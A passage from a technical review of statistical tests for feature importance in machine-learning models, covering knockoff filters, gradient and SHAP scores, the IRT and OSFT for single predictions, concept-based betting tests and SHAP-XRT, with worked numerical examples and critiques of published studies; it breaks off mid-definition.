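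The two classification runs show why the simulated feature's p-value does not apply to the SHAP cut-off it sets. The feature's p-value was 0.0007 in the first run and 0.0037 in the second, so it was less strongly related to the outcome in the second. Yet its SHAP score was 31 times higher there, because the model no longer included two better features. A t-test uses one feature at a time, whereas a SHAP score depends on all the features in the model. Scoring higher than a simulated feature with p = 0.01 therefore does not mean that a null feature had a 1% chance of scoring so high. A flexible model can also fit chance patterns that leave the two class means equal, which raises a null feature's SHAP score but not its significance in a t-test.

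The package sets the cut-off at the lowest importance score among all features that pass the classical test, not only the simulated one. If a real feature passes the test but the model ignores it because another feature carries the same information, the cut-off can fall to almost zero. In the regression example, by contrast, the simulated feature's adjusted p-value was 0.0104, just over the limit of 0.01, so no feature passed. The package therefore marked nothing as significant, not even the feature that determined the outcome.

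Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025), in a poster on *XAItest*, tested the system on six kinds of pattern with four kinds of model. They call simThresh efficient and effective for setting statistical thresholds, and recommend combining it with a single decision tree. They neither report how many null features it wrongly selected nor claim to control an error rate. Unlike older methods, simThresh gives no p-value, only a yes or no for each feature.

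One of those older methods is PIMP, which shuffles the outcome many times, retrains the model each time, and compares the real scores with those from the shuffled data. It is slower, and with too few shuffles its p-values can't get small enough to survive a correction for multiple testing. In the tutorial's example with 13 features and 20 shuffles, one null feature and all three informative ones got the smallest possible p-value, 1/21, and none was significant after a Bonferroni correction. The tutorial recommends at least 100 shuffles, but with 13 features it would take at least 259 for any feature to be significant at 0.05 after that correction.

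### Noise that is correlated with nothing

The choice of control is a problem that more runs or a better formula would not fix. A random column is independent of the outcome and of every other feature, so a real feature can be expected to score like one only if it is also independent of them all. Scoring higher than the noise is therefore evidence against this joint independence, which is a narrower hypothesis than either the marginal or the conditional null. For example, a suppressor variable satisfies the marginal null but will score higher than a random column because the model uses it.

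For the conditional null, suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ but adds nothing to it. Many models penalise large weights to avoid overfitting. If both features have a standard deviation of 1 and a linear model minimises

average squared error + 0.1 × (w₁² + w₂²),

then with unlimited data it gives x₁ a weight of 0.725 and x₂ a weight of 0.225. Sharing the weight between two similar features lowers the penalty. A random column gets a weight of exactly zero, since it cannot stand in for x₁. So x₂ will beat any number of random columns, and collecting more data makes this false selection more certain. A shuffled copy of x₂ is no better, because shuffling also breaks its correlation with x₁.

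Barber and Candès (2014) measured this effect in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* by simulating 300 observations of 100 features, each pair with a correlation of 0.3, and an outcome that depended on 30 of them. They added a shuffled copy of each feature and fitted the lasso, a regression method that gives many features a weight of zero. As they relaxed the penalty on the weights, many of the null features, those that did not affect the outcome, entered the model long before most of the shuffled copies, because only the original features were correlated with the 30 that mattered. With a target FDR of 20%, the actual FDR over 1,000 trials was 45.6%.

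Shuffling the outcome, a common check, does not reveal this problem. It makes every feature irrelevant, so no null feature can resemble an informative one. Sinha and colleagues ran this check on their real datasets, and their method selected nothing. Barber and Candès note that permutation methods can work well when no feature matters and still fail when some do. When they replaced the shuffled copies of the features with knockoffs, which keep the correlations with the other features, the FDR in the same simulation fell to 12.3%.

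## Knockoff copies as controls for gradient and SHAP scores

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but carries no extra information about the outcome. This makes it a fairer control than a column of independent noise. The analyst creates a knockoff for every feature, trains a model on the originals and knockoffs together, and selects the features that clearly outscore their knockoffs.

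Candès and colleagues define knockoffs by two conditions:

- **Exchangeability.** Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
- **No information about the outcome.** Given the original features, the knockoffs are independent of the outcome. This holds automatically if the analyst creates them without looking at the outcome.

With three genes, for example, the columns (x₁, x₂, x₃, x̃₁, x̃₂, x̃₃) must have the same joint distribution as (x₁, x̃₂, x̃₃, x̃₁, x₂, x₃), and the same must hold for every other choice of genes to swap.

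If the features are independent of each other, fresh random draws meet both conditions. If they are jointly normal, exchangeability fixes every correlation except the one between a feature and its own knockoff. That correlation should be as low as possible. An exact duplicate of every column would also meet both conditions, but no feature could outscore its duplicate. Strong correlations between the features reduce power by limiting how much a knockoff can differ from its feature.

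Knockoffs solve the problem that defeated random columns, where a penalised linear model gave weight to x₂ only because of its correlation of 0.9 with x₁. If each knockoff is to have the same correlation with its original, the lowest possible value in that example is 0.8. Adding such knockoffs to the same model changes the weights as follows:

| Column | Without knockoffs | With knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
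| x₁ | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| x₂ | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Knockoff of x₁ | – | −0.09 |
| Knockoff of x₂ | – | 0.24 |

The knockoff of x₂ can stand in for x₁ as well as x₂ itself can, so the two get equal weights.

### Why the signs are coin flips

Let Zⱼ be the score of feature j and Z̃ⱼ the score of its knockoff. The usual test statistic is the difference

Wⱼ = Zⱼ − Z̃ⱼ.

With absolute weights as scores, W is 0.58 − 0.09 = 0.49 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In a finite sample, W for x₂ would not be exactly zero, but it would be equally likely to be positive or negative.

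This follows from the sign-flip property: swapping a feature with its knockoff turns Wⱼ into −Wⱼ and leaves every other W unchanged. Suppose feature j satisfies the conditional null, meaning that the outcome does not depend on it once the other features are known. Swapping it with its knockoff then leaves the joint distribution of the features, the knockoffs and the outcome unchanged. Since the swap also reverses the sign of Wⱼ, Wⱼ and −Wⱼ must have the same distribution. The same argument works for any group of null features at once, so their signs behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, whatever the sizes of the W's.

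### The threshold rule

Every null feature with a large positive W should thus have, on average, a counterpart with an equally large negative W. Counting the negative values gives an estimate of the number of false selections. For a target FDR of q, the rule is to find the smallest t for which

(1 + number of W at or below −t) / (number of W at or above t) ≤ q,

and to select every feature with W at or above t. The candidates for t are the absolute values of the W's. Here is the calculation for 12 invented genes with q = 0.2, sorted by the size of W:

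| W | t | W at or below −t | W at or above t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| −0.38 | 0.38 | 1 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 7 | 0.29 |
| 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 | 10 | 0.20 |
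| −0.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 10 | 0.30 |

The smallest t that meets the target is 0.12, so the rule selects ten genes. If the gene with W = 0.12 had scored −0.12 instead, the threshold would have been 0.44 and the rule would have selected five.

The numerator is never below 1, so a nonempty list must contain at least 1/q features, which is five at q = 0.2, ten at 0.1 and twenty at 0.05. Suppose only three features matter among many, and they have the three largest W's. At q = 0.2 the rule can select them only if at least two null features join the list. This happens about a quarter of the time, mostly when the next two W's are both positive, and at least 40% of the list is then false. The rest of the time the rule selects nothing. The FDR is still below 0.2 because it is an average over all lists, and the empty ones count as having no false selections.

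The proof that the FDR is at most q is short. Let V be the number of null features selected, R the total number selected, and N the number of null features with W at or below −t. Then

V/R = V/(1 + N) × (1 + N)/R.

The rule keeps the second factor at or below q. Suppose t is fixed and m null features have a W of size t or more. Their signs are coin flips, so the expected value of V/(1 + N) is 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, which is below 1. Barber and Candès proved that it is still at most 1 when the rule picks t from the data.

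Without the added 1 in the numerator, the theorem bounds only the expected value of V/(R + 1/q), which is a weak guarantee for short lists. At q = 0.2, a list of five selections, all false, would count as 50% false instead of 100%.

### Which scores can be used

The argument does not depend on what the scores measure, so they can be gradients, SHAP values or regression weights. The analyst may even fit two kinds of model and use the one with the lower cross-validated error. A poor score lowers power but does not raise the FDR above q.

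The fitting procedure must, however, treat originals and knockoffs alike, so that swapping an original with its knockoff in the training data swaps their scores and changes nothing else. The method for choosing settings must meet the same condition. Candès and colleagues allow cross-validation to set the lasso's penalty, for example, because the result does not depend on which column is the original. A tree-building algorithm that breaks ties in favour of the leftmost column would violate the condition if the originals came first.

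Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) prove in *Knockoffs for the Mass* that the symmetry only needs to hold in distribution. A neural network can therefore satisfy it despite starting from random weights, as long as those weights are drawn in the same way for the original and knockoff columns.

A more serious restriction is that the model must be trained on the knockoffs alongside the original features. A hospital's existing diagnostic model has no inputs for knockoffs, so an analyst cannot apply the rule to its SHAP values. The analyst must instead train a new model with twice as many inputs, and the result is more about the data than about either model.

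The rule bounds the FDR under the conditional null, for one list drawn from a whole dataset. Selecting a suppressor variable therefore counts as correct. The bound does not apply to an individual patient, for whom a correctly selected gene may be irrelevant. Versions of the rule for single predictions test a different null hypothesis.

### Gradient scores and the Swap Integral

Gimenez and colleagues trained neural networks on features and knockoffs together and tried several scores. For gradients and integrated gradients, they averaged the values over all cases to get one score per column. For other scores, they replaced a column and measured how much the network's accuracy fell.

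The standard replacement for a column is a shuffled version of it, which turned out to reduce power. Shuffling can create cases unlike anything in the training data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retired children. A network's output for such cases is arbitrary, so its accuracy can fall sharply even when the shuffled column is a knockoff. The knockoff then gets a high score, which hides the importance of the original column. In simulations with data from a mixture of normal distributions, the power of the permutation score fell steadily as the number of components grew.

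Gimenez and colleagues replaced each feature with its knockoff instead, and each knockoff with its feature, which keeps the altered cases realistic. Their preferred score, the Swap Integral, extends this idea by moving the feature gradually:

x(λ) = x + λ(x̃ − x).

At λ = 0 the feature has its real value, and at λ = 1 it has the knockoff's value. The score adds up the loss of accuracy from λ = 0 to λ = 10. The later part of this path leaves the range of realistic data, but an early change in the prediction affects more of the total. Ending the path anywhere between 5 and 15 gave similar results.

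The simulated outcomes were polynomial functions of some of the features, with 5, 10 or 20 components in the mixture. The Swap Integral had the highest power of the five scores compared, and all five kept the FDR within its target. A lasso-based score had almost no power on a polynomial outcome because a linear model could not fit that outcome. Gradients are therefore a valid score, but not the one most likely to find the relevant features.

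### When the feature model is wrong

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the features. To show what can happen otherwise, Gimenez and colleagues simulated 30 features from a mixture of three normal distributions, each with its own correlations. Ten features affected a yes-or-no outcome, ten were null but correlated with those, and ten were null and independent of them. The scores were the absolute values of logistic regression weights, and the target FDR was 0.2.

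The FDR over 40 repetitions was 0.18 with knockoffs based on a mixture of three normal distributions and 0.56 with knockoffs based on a single normal distribution.

The single distribution failed because the correlations nearly vanished when the three components were pooled. This can happen if two genes rise together in one group of patients and move in opposite directions in another. The knockoffs were then little better than independent noise. The ten correlated null features scored well and their knockoffs scored close to zero, so the rule selected those features.

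How much damage a given error can do is the subject of a theorem by Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*. Let P be the true distribution of feature j given the other features, and Q the distribution used to build the knockoffs. For each feature they define

Dⱼ = Σ log [P(xᵢⱼ) Q(x̃ᵢⱼ) / (Q(xᵢⱼ) P(x̃ᵢⱼ))], summed over the observations i.

This is zero if Q is correct, and large if the data make it easy to tell the feature from its knockoff. For any ε ≥ 0,

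FDR ≤ q × e^ε + P(the largest Dⱼ among the null features exceeds ε).

At q = 0.2, the first term is 0.22 if ε = 0.1 and 0.54 if ε = 1. Because D is a sum over observations, the same flaw in the feature model produces a larger D in a larger study. An average contribution of 0.001 per patient adds up to 0.1 for 100 patients and 1 for 1,000.

The bound describes the worst case, so the actual FDR may be much lower, but Barber and colleagues show that in some settings no general bound could be much tighter. Their theorem assumes that Q is fixed in advance, for example by estimating it from separate data, and that P and Q allow the same values. *Gold after Randomized Sand* (2025) proves a similar result for a newer variant of knockoffs. Genetics is a favourable case because good models of how genetic variants are correlated already exist, and many genomes without outcome data are available to refine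 them.

In most other fields the feature model is harder to check. Gimenez and colleagues also applied their method to cancer in UK Biobank, modeling the features as a mixture of nine normal distributions. At a target FDR of 0.3, the rule selected 14 of 284 features, including the number of cigarettes smoked per day and wine intake. They chose this high target because a lower one requires a longer list of selected features. A target of 0.3 allows about four false selections among the 14, provided that the mixture is accurate enough. They could not measure the FDR on real data, and say only that they expect the model to be good enough.

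### SHAP differences for identifying equations

*Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs* (Thanasutives, Ke and Kawahara, 2026) uses knockoffs to identify the equation that produced a set of noisy measurements. The features are candidate terms, such as a quantity's square or its rate of change in space, and a null feature is a term that does not belong in the equation. The method fits a sparse linear model to the terms and their knockoffs, and defines W as the difference in mean absolute SHAP value between each term and its knockoff.

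In a linear model, this value is proportional to the feature's absolute weight. A feature and its knockoff have the same distribution, so W is practically a rescaled difference between their weights. SHAP adds little here except speed. The Swap Integral gave the same error shares and list lengths as SHAP, but took 67 seconds on the simplest equation, compared with 6 for SHAP.

A new set of knockoffs can lead to a different list, so Thanasutives and colleagues combined the evidence from 100 sets using a procedure that preserves the FDR bound. At their strictest setting, with a target of 0.25 that rose to 0.27 for one equation, the results were:

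| Equation | True terms | Terms selected | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 2 | 7 | 71% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Reaction–diffusion (two equations) | 7 and 7 | 11 and 11 | 36% and 36% |
| Gray–Scott (two equations) | 6 and 5 | 6 and 5 | 0% and 0% |

The lists included every true term. The false share averaged 28% over the seven lists, close to the 25% target. The target bounds the average, so one list with 71% false terms does not contradict it. Part of the excess is also unavoidable, because a 25% target requires at least four selections, and any list that recovers a two-term equation must therefore include at least two false terms. This minimum should have ruled out the three-term list for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, so the software seems to depart from the published formula.

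The procedure does not guarantee that the FDR stays within the chosen target. If it finds fewer than two terms, it raises the target in steps of 0.01, so the theorem bounds the FDR only by the highest target allowed. The default maximum is 1, which gives no useful bound because the FDR can never exceed 1.

The feature model is a joint normal distribution with correlations estimated from the measurements. Many candidate terms are powers and products of the same quantity, averaged over small regions, and there is no obvious reason for these to be jointly normal. Later steps removed the remaining false terms and recovered all five systems exactly, but Thanasutives and colleagues say these steps have no formal guarantee.

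### Features inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder represents a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers often look for features related to a particular concept, but with thousands of candidates, some will appear related by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to this problem using Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

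Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features without using the labels, so this step does not bias the test. The score was each feature's absolute weight in a penalised logistic regression, not a gradient or SHAP value. At a target FDR of 0.1, the rule selected 129 features.

The feature model is again the weak point. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but the real features are never negative and are often exactly zero. For example, the feature with the third-highest W was active in only 5% of the sentences. A normally distributed knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to distinguish from the original, and exchangeability fails. The theorem on approximate feature models does not help, because it requires the two distributions to allow the same values. The 129 selections may well include many relevant features, but the claim that at most 10% are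 false on average has no support without a simulation in which the relevant features are known.

Some of the interpretation also goes too far. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no information about sentiment, but a feature may miss the threshold because the test lacked power. Enkhbayar also treats features with strongly negative W's as misleading patterns, although null features should have negative W's half the time. The labels describe the reviews, not the model's output, so a selected feature need not influence anything the language model does.

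### Pairs of features

*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extends knockoffs to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Its method, Diamond, scores every pair of columns, including pairs that contain knockoffs.

Standard interaction scores tend to be high for any two features that are important individually, even if the two do not interact. Pairs that contain knockoffs rarely get this boost, so they are poor controls. Diamond therefore predicts each pair's score from the individual scores of its two features and subtracts the prediction. In simulations with a target FDR of 0.2, it controlled the FDR only with this correction.

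Diamond's threshold rule also differs from the one for single features. It estimates the number of false pairs as the number of selected pairs with one knockoff minus the number with two, without adding 1. The proof for single features therefore does not apply, and the evidence for Diamond comes from the simulations.

The tests used ten outcome functions and 30 features drawn independently of each other. Chen and colleagues report that Diamond controlled the FDR even with knockoffs that were meant to be invalid, which they made by shuffling each column. But shuffling independent features produces practically valid knockoffs, so this test does not show that Diamond can tolerate a wrong feature model.

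On data about gene regulation in fruit fly embryos, three of the top five pairs from a standard neural network were already known to interact physically, as were all five from a transformer. Yang Lu, who led the work, says in UW-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions* that biologists can often afford to test only about ten interactions. The FDR is an average over the whole list, and the lowest-ranked pairs are usually more likely to be false than the top ones, so the article's description of it as the odds that an interaction is wrong does not apply to each pair individually.

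## Testing single predictions by replacing features: the IRT and the OSFT

Knockoffs require a newly trained model and bound the FDR for a list of features that describes a whole dataset. An oncologist using an existing model for one patient instead needs to test which genes affected that patient's recommendation. Burns and colleagues developed two such tests, the Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) and the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT). Both replace a feature, or a group of features such as an image patch, with a plausible substitute and compare the model's outputs before and after. The IRT draws many substitutes for each feature or group, while the OSFT draws one.

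### Why the conditional null fails for a model's output

When the response is the model's own output, the conditional null is false for almost every feature. It requires the output to be exactly the same for every value that feature j can take given the other features. This happens if the model ignores the feature or the other features determine its value.

Neither is common in a neural network that classifies photographs. Such networks are usually dense, meaning that every input feeds into the output. Changing one background pixel might move the probability of "dog" from 0.97310 to 0.97309, which is enough to make the null false for that pixel. If the null is false for every pixel, FDR control does not help, because a list of all the pixels would then contain no false selections.

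### The replacement null

Burns and colleagues instead ask whether the prediction differs from what one would expect if uninformative values replaced the feature. Let x_S be the observed values in the part being tested and x_rest the remaining values. The null hypothesis is that

f(x_S, x_rest) and f(X̃_S, x_rest) have the same distribution,

where X̃_S is a random draw from a replacement generator Q that sees only x_rest. For images, the generator can be an inpainting model, which fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings. This is the model null applied to one input.

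As Teneggi and colleagues note, the first of the two outputs in this definition is a fixed number. It has the same distribution as the second, random output only if no replacement ever changes the output, and a dense network violates that condition too. The null is therefore useful only if the observed values are also treated as a random draw. It then means that x_S is an ordinary draw from the generator as far as the output is concerned. A background pixel with a tiny influence can satisfy this version.

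### The Interpretability Randomization Test

The IRT adapts the conditional randomization test to a single input:

1. Choose the parts to test and a statistic T, such as the model's probability for one class. Compute T for the original input.
2. For one part, draw K replacements from the generator and leave the rest of the input as it is.
3. Run the model on each altered input and compute T again.
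4. Compute p = (1 + number of altered inputs with T at least as high as the original) / (K + 1).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every part, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

The earlier model of three mutations, f = 0.6x₁ + x₂x₃, shows what the p-values measure. Suppose that the mutations occur independently, in 1%, 1% and 30% of patients, and that the generator draws them at those rates. For a patient with all three, 999 replacements of each mutation give the following results on average:

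| Mutation | Share of patients with it | Output without it (1.6 with it) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1% | 1.0 | 0.011 |
| x₂ | 1% | 0.6 | 0.011 |
| x₃ | 30% | 0.6 | 0.301 |

At a target FDR of 0.2, the procedure selects the first two mutations. The third plays the same role in the model as the second, but it is common, so 30% of the replacements leave the output unchanged. The p-value measures how unusual the observed output is among the replacements, not how far the output moves.

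This can produce odd selections. Take the model f = 5x₁ + 0.001x₂, with independent standard normal features, and a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The p-values are about 0.16 and 0.002, so at a target of 0.05 the IRT selects x₂, which adds 0.003 to the output, and leaves out x₁, which adds 5. The replacement null keeps a dense network from making every feature non-null, but a feature with a negligible effect can still be selected if its value is rare.

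### The One-Shot Feature Test

The IRT needs K replacements and K runs of the model for every part it tests. That is expensive when the generator is itself a large neural network. The OSFT reduces both numbers to one:

1. Draw a single replacement for each part i.
2. Run the model on the original input and on each altered input.
3. Compute Wᵢ = T(original) − T(input with part i replaced).
4. Apply the knockoff threshold rule to the W's.

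If x_S is an ordinary draw from the generator, swapping it with its replacement does not change the probabilities, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The negative W's can therefore estimate the number of false selections, as they do for knockoffs. Burns and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the FDR stays within the target if the tests are independent. The algorithm printed in their paper has a sign error, so anyone implementing the test should follow the theorem instead.

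Unlike the IRT, the OSFT accounts for the size of the change. In the example with 5x₁ + 0.001x₂, W is around 0.003 for x₂ and averages 5 for x₁, so x₂ ranks far below x₁. But one replacement gives a noisy measurement. In about 16% of cases, the replacement for x₁ is higher than the patient's value of 1, so W is negative.

The threshold rule also has a minimum list length, which is five at a target of 0.2. If four patches of a photograph determine its classification, a test of that photograph alone will usually select nothing. An analyst can pool patches from many photographs, but the FDR then applies to the pooled list, not to the explanation of any one photograph.

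### Results on simulated data

Burns and colleagues simulated inputs from two distributions and tested two models, so that they knew which features should count as important. They compared the IRT and the OSFT with six existing methods, including LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. The existing methods have no cut-off that corresponds to a target FDR, so Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to set their cut-offs. This favours the existing methods, because users don't have the correct answers.

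At a target of 0.2, the FDR exceeded the target only once, at 0.212, a small excess that may be simulation noise. Burns and colleagues report that both tests had high power relative to the existing methods. In one setting, however, the IRT selected nothing, so its FDR and power were both zero.

A randomization test can find no significant features even when the features matter. One possible cause is too few replacements, which limit how small the p-values can get.

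Ties are another possible cause. If a model's output can take only a few values, and 30% of the replacements leave it unchanged, the p-value will be about 0.3 or higher however many replacements the analyst draws. Ties are less of a problem for the OSFT. The same feature gets W = 0 in 30% of cases but can get a positive W in the rest, so a group of such features can still pass the threshold together.

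### Results on images and text

For an image classifier, Burns and colleagues drew boxes by hand around 222 patches, and the test selected 72 of them. To check stability, they shifted the boxes by a pixel and repeated the test. The average overlap, measured as the number of patches in both selections divided by the number in either, was 0.749. Two lists of 72 patches with that overlap would have about 62 in common. A one-pixel shift barely changes what a patch shows, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the inpainting and from patches close to the threshold.

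The text study was much larger, covering 95,518 words. At a target FDR of 0.15, the test selected about 4% of them, or roughly 3,800. If the FDR were 0.15, about 570 of these selections would be false on average.

A study of this size would be hard to do with the IRT. For 4% of the words to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at this target, p-values would have to be as low as 0.006. That requires at least 166 replacements per word, or almost 16 million in total, whereas the OSFT needs only one per word, or 95,518 in total.

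Burns and colleagues report that the selected features explain the predictions intuitively. This is encouraging, but it does not measure the FDR, because nobody knows which features should be selected for these models. A correct selection can also look like a mistake, such as selecting the water when a classifier recognises boats by the water around them.

### Dependence on the replacement generator

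Every result of these tests depends on the generator as well as the model. In one of Burns and colleagues' images, the test wrongly selected a patch because of poor inpainting. A smear or a sharp edge in the filled area can lower the model's confidence even if the patch's original content was irrelevant.

A generator can also restore the original too well. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its eyes and an analyst replaces one of them. A capable inpainting model uses the rest of the face to paint another eye, so the classifier's output does not change and the test does not select the patch. This decision is correct under the replacement null, but a user who wants to know what the classifier relies on would consider the eye a missed feature.

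*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) describes a trade-off in choosing replacements. Crude replacements, such as a blurred or blank patch, cause false positives because the altered image looks unlike the training data. Realistic replacements reduce these errors but can cause false negatives if they are too similar to the original. The paper uses knockoffs as replacements because they should be realistic but as different from the original as possible.

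Popescu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, using neural networks to generate the knockoffs. The knockoffs best balanced realism and difference from the original when the generator's internal summary of an image had 5 values. With 16, the generator overfitted and the balance was poor. They measured how compact and informative the explanations were, but not how often they included null features, so the experiment does not show that knockoff replacements control an error rate.

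A formula that Barber and colleagues derived for knockoffs shows how a mismatch between the generator and reality affects the signs of the W's. Let P be the true distribution of a word given the surrounding text, and Q the generator's distribution. The odds that the original word is a and the replacement b, rather than the other way round, are

P(a) Q(b) / [P(b) Q(a)].

Suppose that reviewers write "superb" in 3% of the gaps of a certain kind and the generator fills in "superb" in 1% of them, while both use "good" in 10%. When one of these words replaces the other, the odds that "superb" was the original are (0.03 × 0.10)/(0.10 × 0.01) = 3, a probability of 75%. If T is the probability that the review is positive, and "superb" raises it more than "good", the W's from these replacements are positive 75% of the time instead of 50%.

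If the generator is perfect, meaning Q equals P, the formula gives even odds for every pair of words, including words that determine the model's output. Over many texts, the positive and negative W's then balance, so the test rarely selects anything. Similarly, when the IRT uses a perfect generator, the p-value of any feature in a randomly chosen input is at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, however strongly the model relies on that feature.

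Selecting many words therefore requires some asymmetry between the originals and their replacements. A useful asymmetry arises if people choose some words to express an opinion, while the generator, which is given only the surrounding text, produces blander ones. The null words are then the ones the generator could just as well have produced, and the FDR bound applies to them. But a defect in the generator also creates an asymmetry, and one cannot tell from the W's alone which of the two is responsible.

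The statistic can also create an asymmetry. An analyst might define T as the probability of whichever class the model predicted for the original input. This favors the original input, because its own prediction determines the class. Suppose there are two classes, and the probability of one of them is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, both for the original and after a replacement. T is then higher for the original 75% of the time. Fixing the class in advance avoids the problem.

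### Dependence between tests

Theorem 1 assumes independent tests, but all tests of the same input share one original output. If that output is unusually high, many W's can be positive at once. Burns and colleagues therefore call the OSFT an approximate method.

In an extreme example, a model takes 20 fair coin flips and outputs 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 if it is even. Replacing any coin with a fresh flip leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so over random inputs every coin satisfies the null. But if the original output is 1, no replacement can raise it, so about ten of the W's are 1 and the rest are 0. With no negative W's and a target of 0.2, the rule selects all the coins with W = 1 if there are at least five. This happens for about half of all inputs, and every selection is false, so the FDR is about 50%.

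Pooling the W's from 100 such inputs under a single threshold fixes the problem in this example. Inputs with an output of 0 contribute negative W's that roughly balance the positive ones, so the rule selects nothing.

Running the test separately on each input and then combining the lists is much riskier. With N inputs and a target of α, Burns and colleagues' bound for the combined list loosens to N × α. This is because the combined list's false share can be as high as the largest false share among the individual lists, and the expected value of that largest share can approach N × α. At a target of 0.2, the bound reaches 1 with five inputs and provides no guarantee.

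The actual error rate can get close to 1 too. Suppose nothing matters in any of 100 images, and each image has at least 20 patches with independent tests. At a target of 0.2, the OSFT selects something from a given image only about 3% of the time. But it selects something from at least one of the 100 images about 97% of the time, and every selection in the combined list is then false.

### Choosing which regions to test

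An image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions, so even an 8 × 8 image has more than 10¹⁹, too many to test and correct for multiple testing. Burns and colleagues tested a manageable number of regions instead. In *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) object that selection bias arises if a human expert or an object detector picks these regions by looking at the image.

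The objection applies because, under the replacement null, a region's content is an ordinary random draw, but an expert who boxes whatever stands out will tend to pick unusual content. In the worst case, the region that stands out most also has the smallest p-value. Among 20 null regions with independent tests, the smallest p-value is at or below 0.05 about 64% of the time. The real bias is probably smaller, because the expert sees the image and not the p-values, but its size is unknown. Correcting for 222 boxes does not account for the regions that the expert looked at but did not box.

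Dividing every image into the same grid, or testing every word of a text, would avoid the bias. However, a fixed grid can cut an object into pieces that are each easy for the generator to restore.

### Testing concepts instead of pixels

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) avoids generating pixels. It tests concepts that a user names, such as "stripes" or "sky". The classifier converts an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Each concept has a list of the same length, which a text encoder can supply. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the amount of that concept in the image. It is much easier to estimate how 20 or so concepts vary together than how 100,000 pixels do.

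For a single image, the null hypothesis is that when a chosen set of concepts is already fixed, fixing one more at its observed amount does not change the distribution of the output. The test draws embeddings that contain the fixed amounts and runs only the last stage of the classifier on them. Many embeddings contain the same amounts of 20 concepts, so the output usually varies even when all 20 are fixed. The test can then compare two distributions instead of comparing a single number with a distribution.

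The test is a series of bets against the null. It starts with a wealth of 1 and at each step stakes part of it on a comparison between an output with the extra concept fixed and an output without it. If the null is true, the bets are fair, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At a level of 0.05, the test rejects the null once the wealth reaches 20.

Testing m concepts raises the requirement to m/α for the first selection, m/(2α) for the second, and so on. For 20 concepts at a target FDR of 0.05, the first three requirements are 400, 200 and about 133. This bounds the FDR regardless of how the tests depend on each other, a guarantee the OSFT lacks. Stronger evidence leads to rejection after fewer bets, so Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects each one.

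The dense-model problem also arises here in another form, because almost any concept will change the distribution of the output a little. A test that can keep drawing embeddings can detect smaller and smaller differences, so the maximum number of draws, which the analyst has to choose, acts as a cut-off on effect size.

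## SHAP-XRT: Shapley contributions as hypothesis tests

The IRT tests a feature while every other feature keeps its observed value. A Shapley value also includes what the feature adds when some of the others are unknown. Teneggi and colleagues define a test for each of these contributions, called the Shapley Explanation Randomization Test (SHAP-XRT). They aim to find out what a large SHAP score means statistically, not to offer a new explanation method.

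### A test for each coalition

Take their patient, whose age, blood pressure, weight and height go into a diagnostic model with an output between 0 and 1. A clinician might ask whether age affects the output once blood pressure and weight are known but height is not. Let X̃_C be an input that keeps the patient's values for the features in coalition C and draws the rest from their distribution given those values. The null hypothesis for feature j and coalition C is that

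f(X̃_{C∪{j}}) and f(X̃_C) have the same distribution.

For the clinician's question, j is age and C contains blood pressure and weight. The test works as follows:

1. Draw L inputs that keep the patient's blood pressure, weight and age, with height filled in at random. Run the model on them and summarise the L outputs in one number t, such as their mean.
2. Draw L inputs that keep only blood pressure and weight, with age and height filled in at random, and summarise the outputs in the same way.
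3. Repeat step 2 until there are K such numbers.
4. Compute p = (1 + how many of the K numbers are at or above t) / (K + 1).

Teneggi and colleagues prove that this p-value is valid for any choice of summary, using the same argument as for the conditional randomization test. When C contains every feature except j, the test is the IRT.

A small p-value means that knowing the patient's age tends to raise the output. To find features that lower the output, the analyst runs the test on 1 − f.

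If the summary is the mean and L is very large, chance variation disappears from both sides of the comparison. The p-value is then 1/(K + 1) if age raises the average output at all, and 1 otherwise. This brings back the problem of dense networks, because the test rejects almost every null where the feature raises the average output, however slightly.

### From contributions to p-values

The link to SHAP is simplest with L = 1, so that t is a single output. Let

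Γ = f(X̃_{C∪{j}}) − f(X̃_C)

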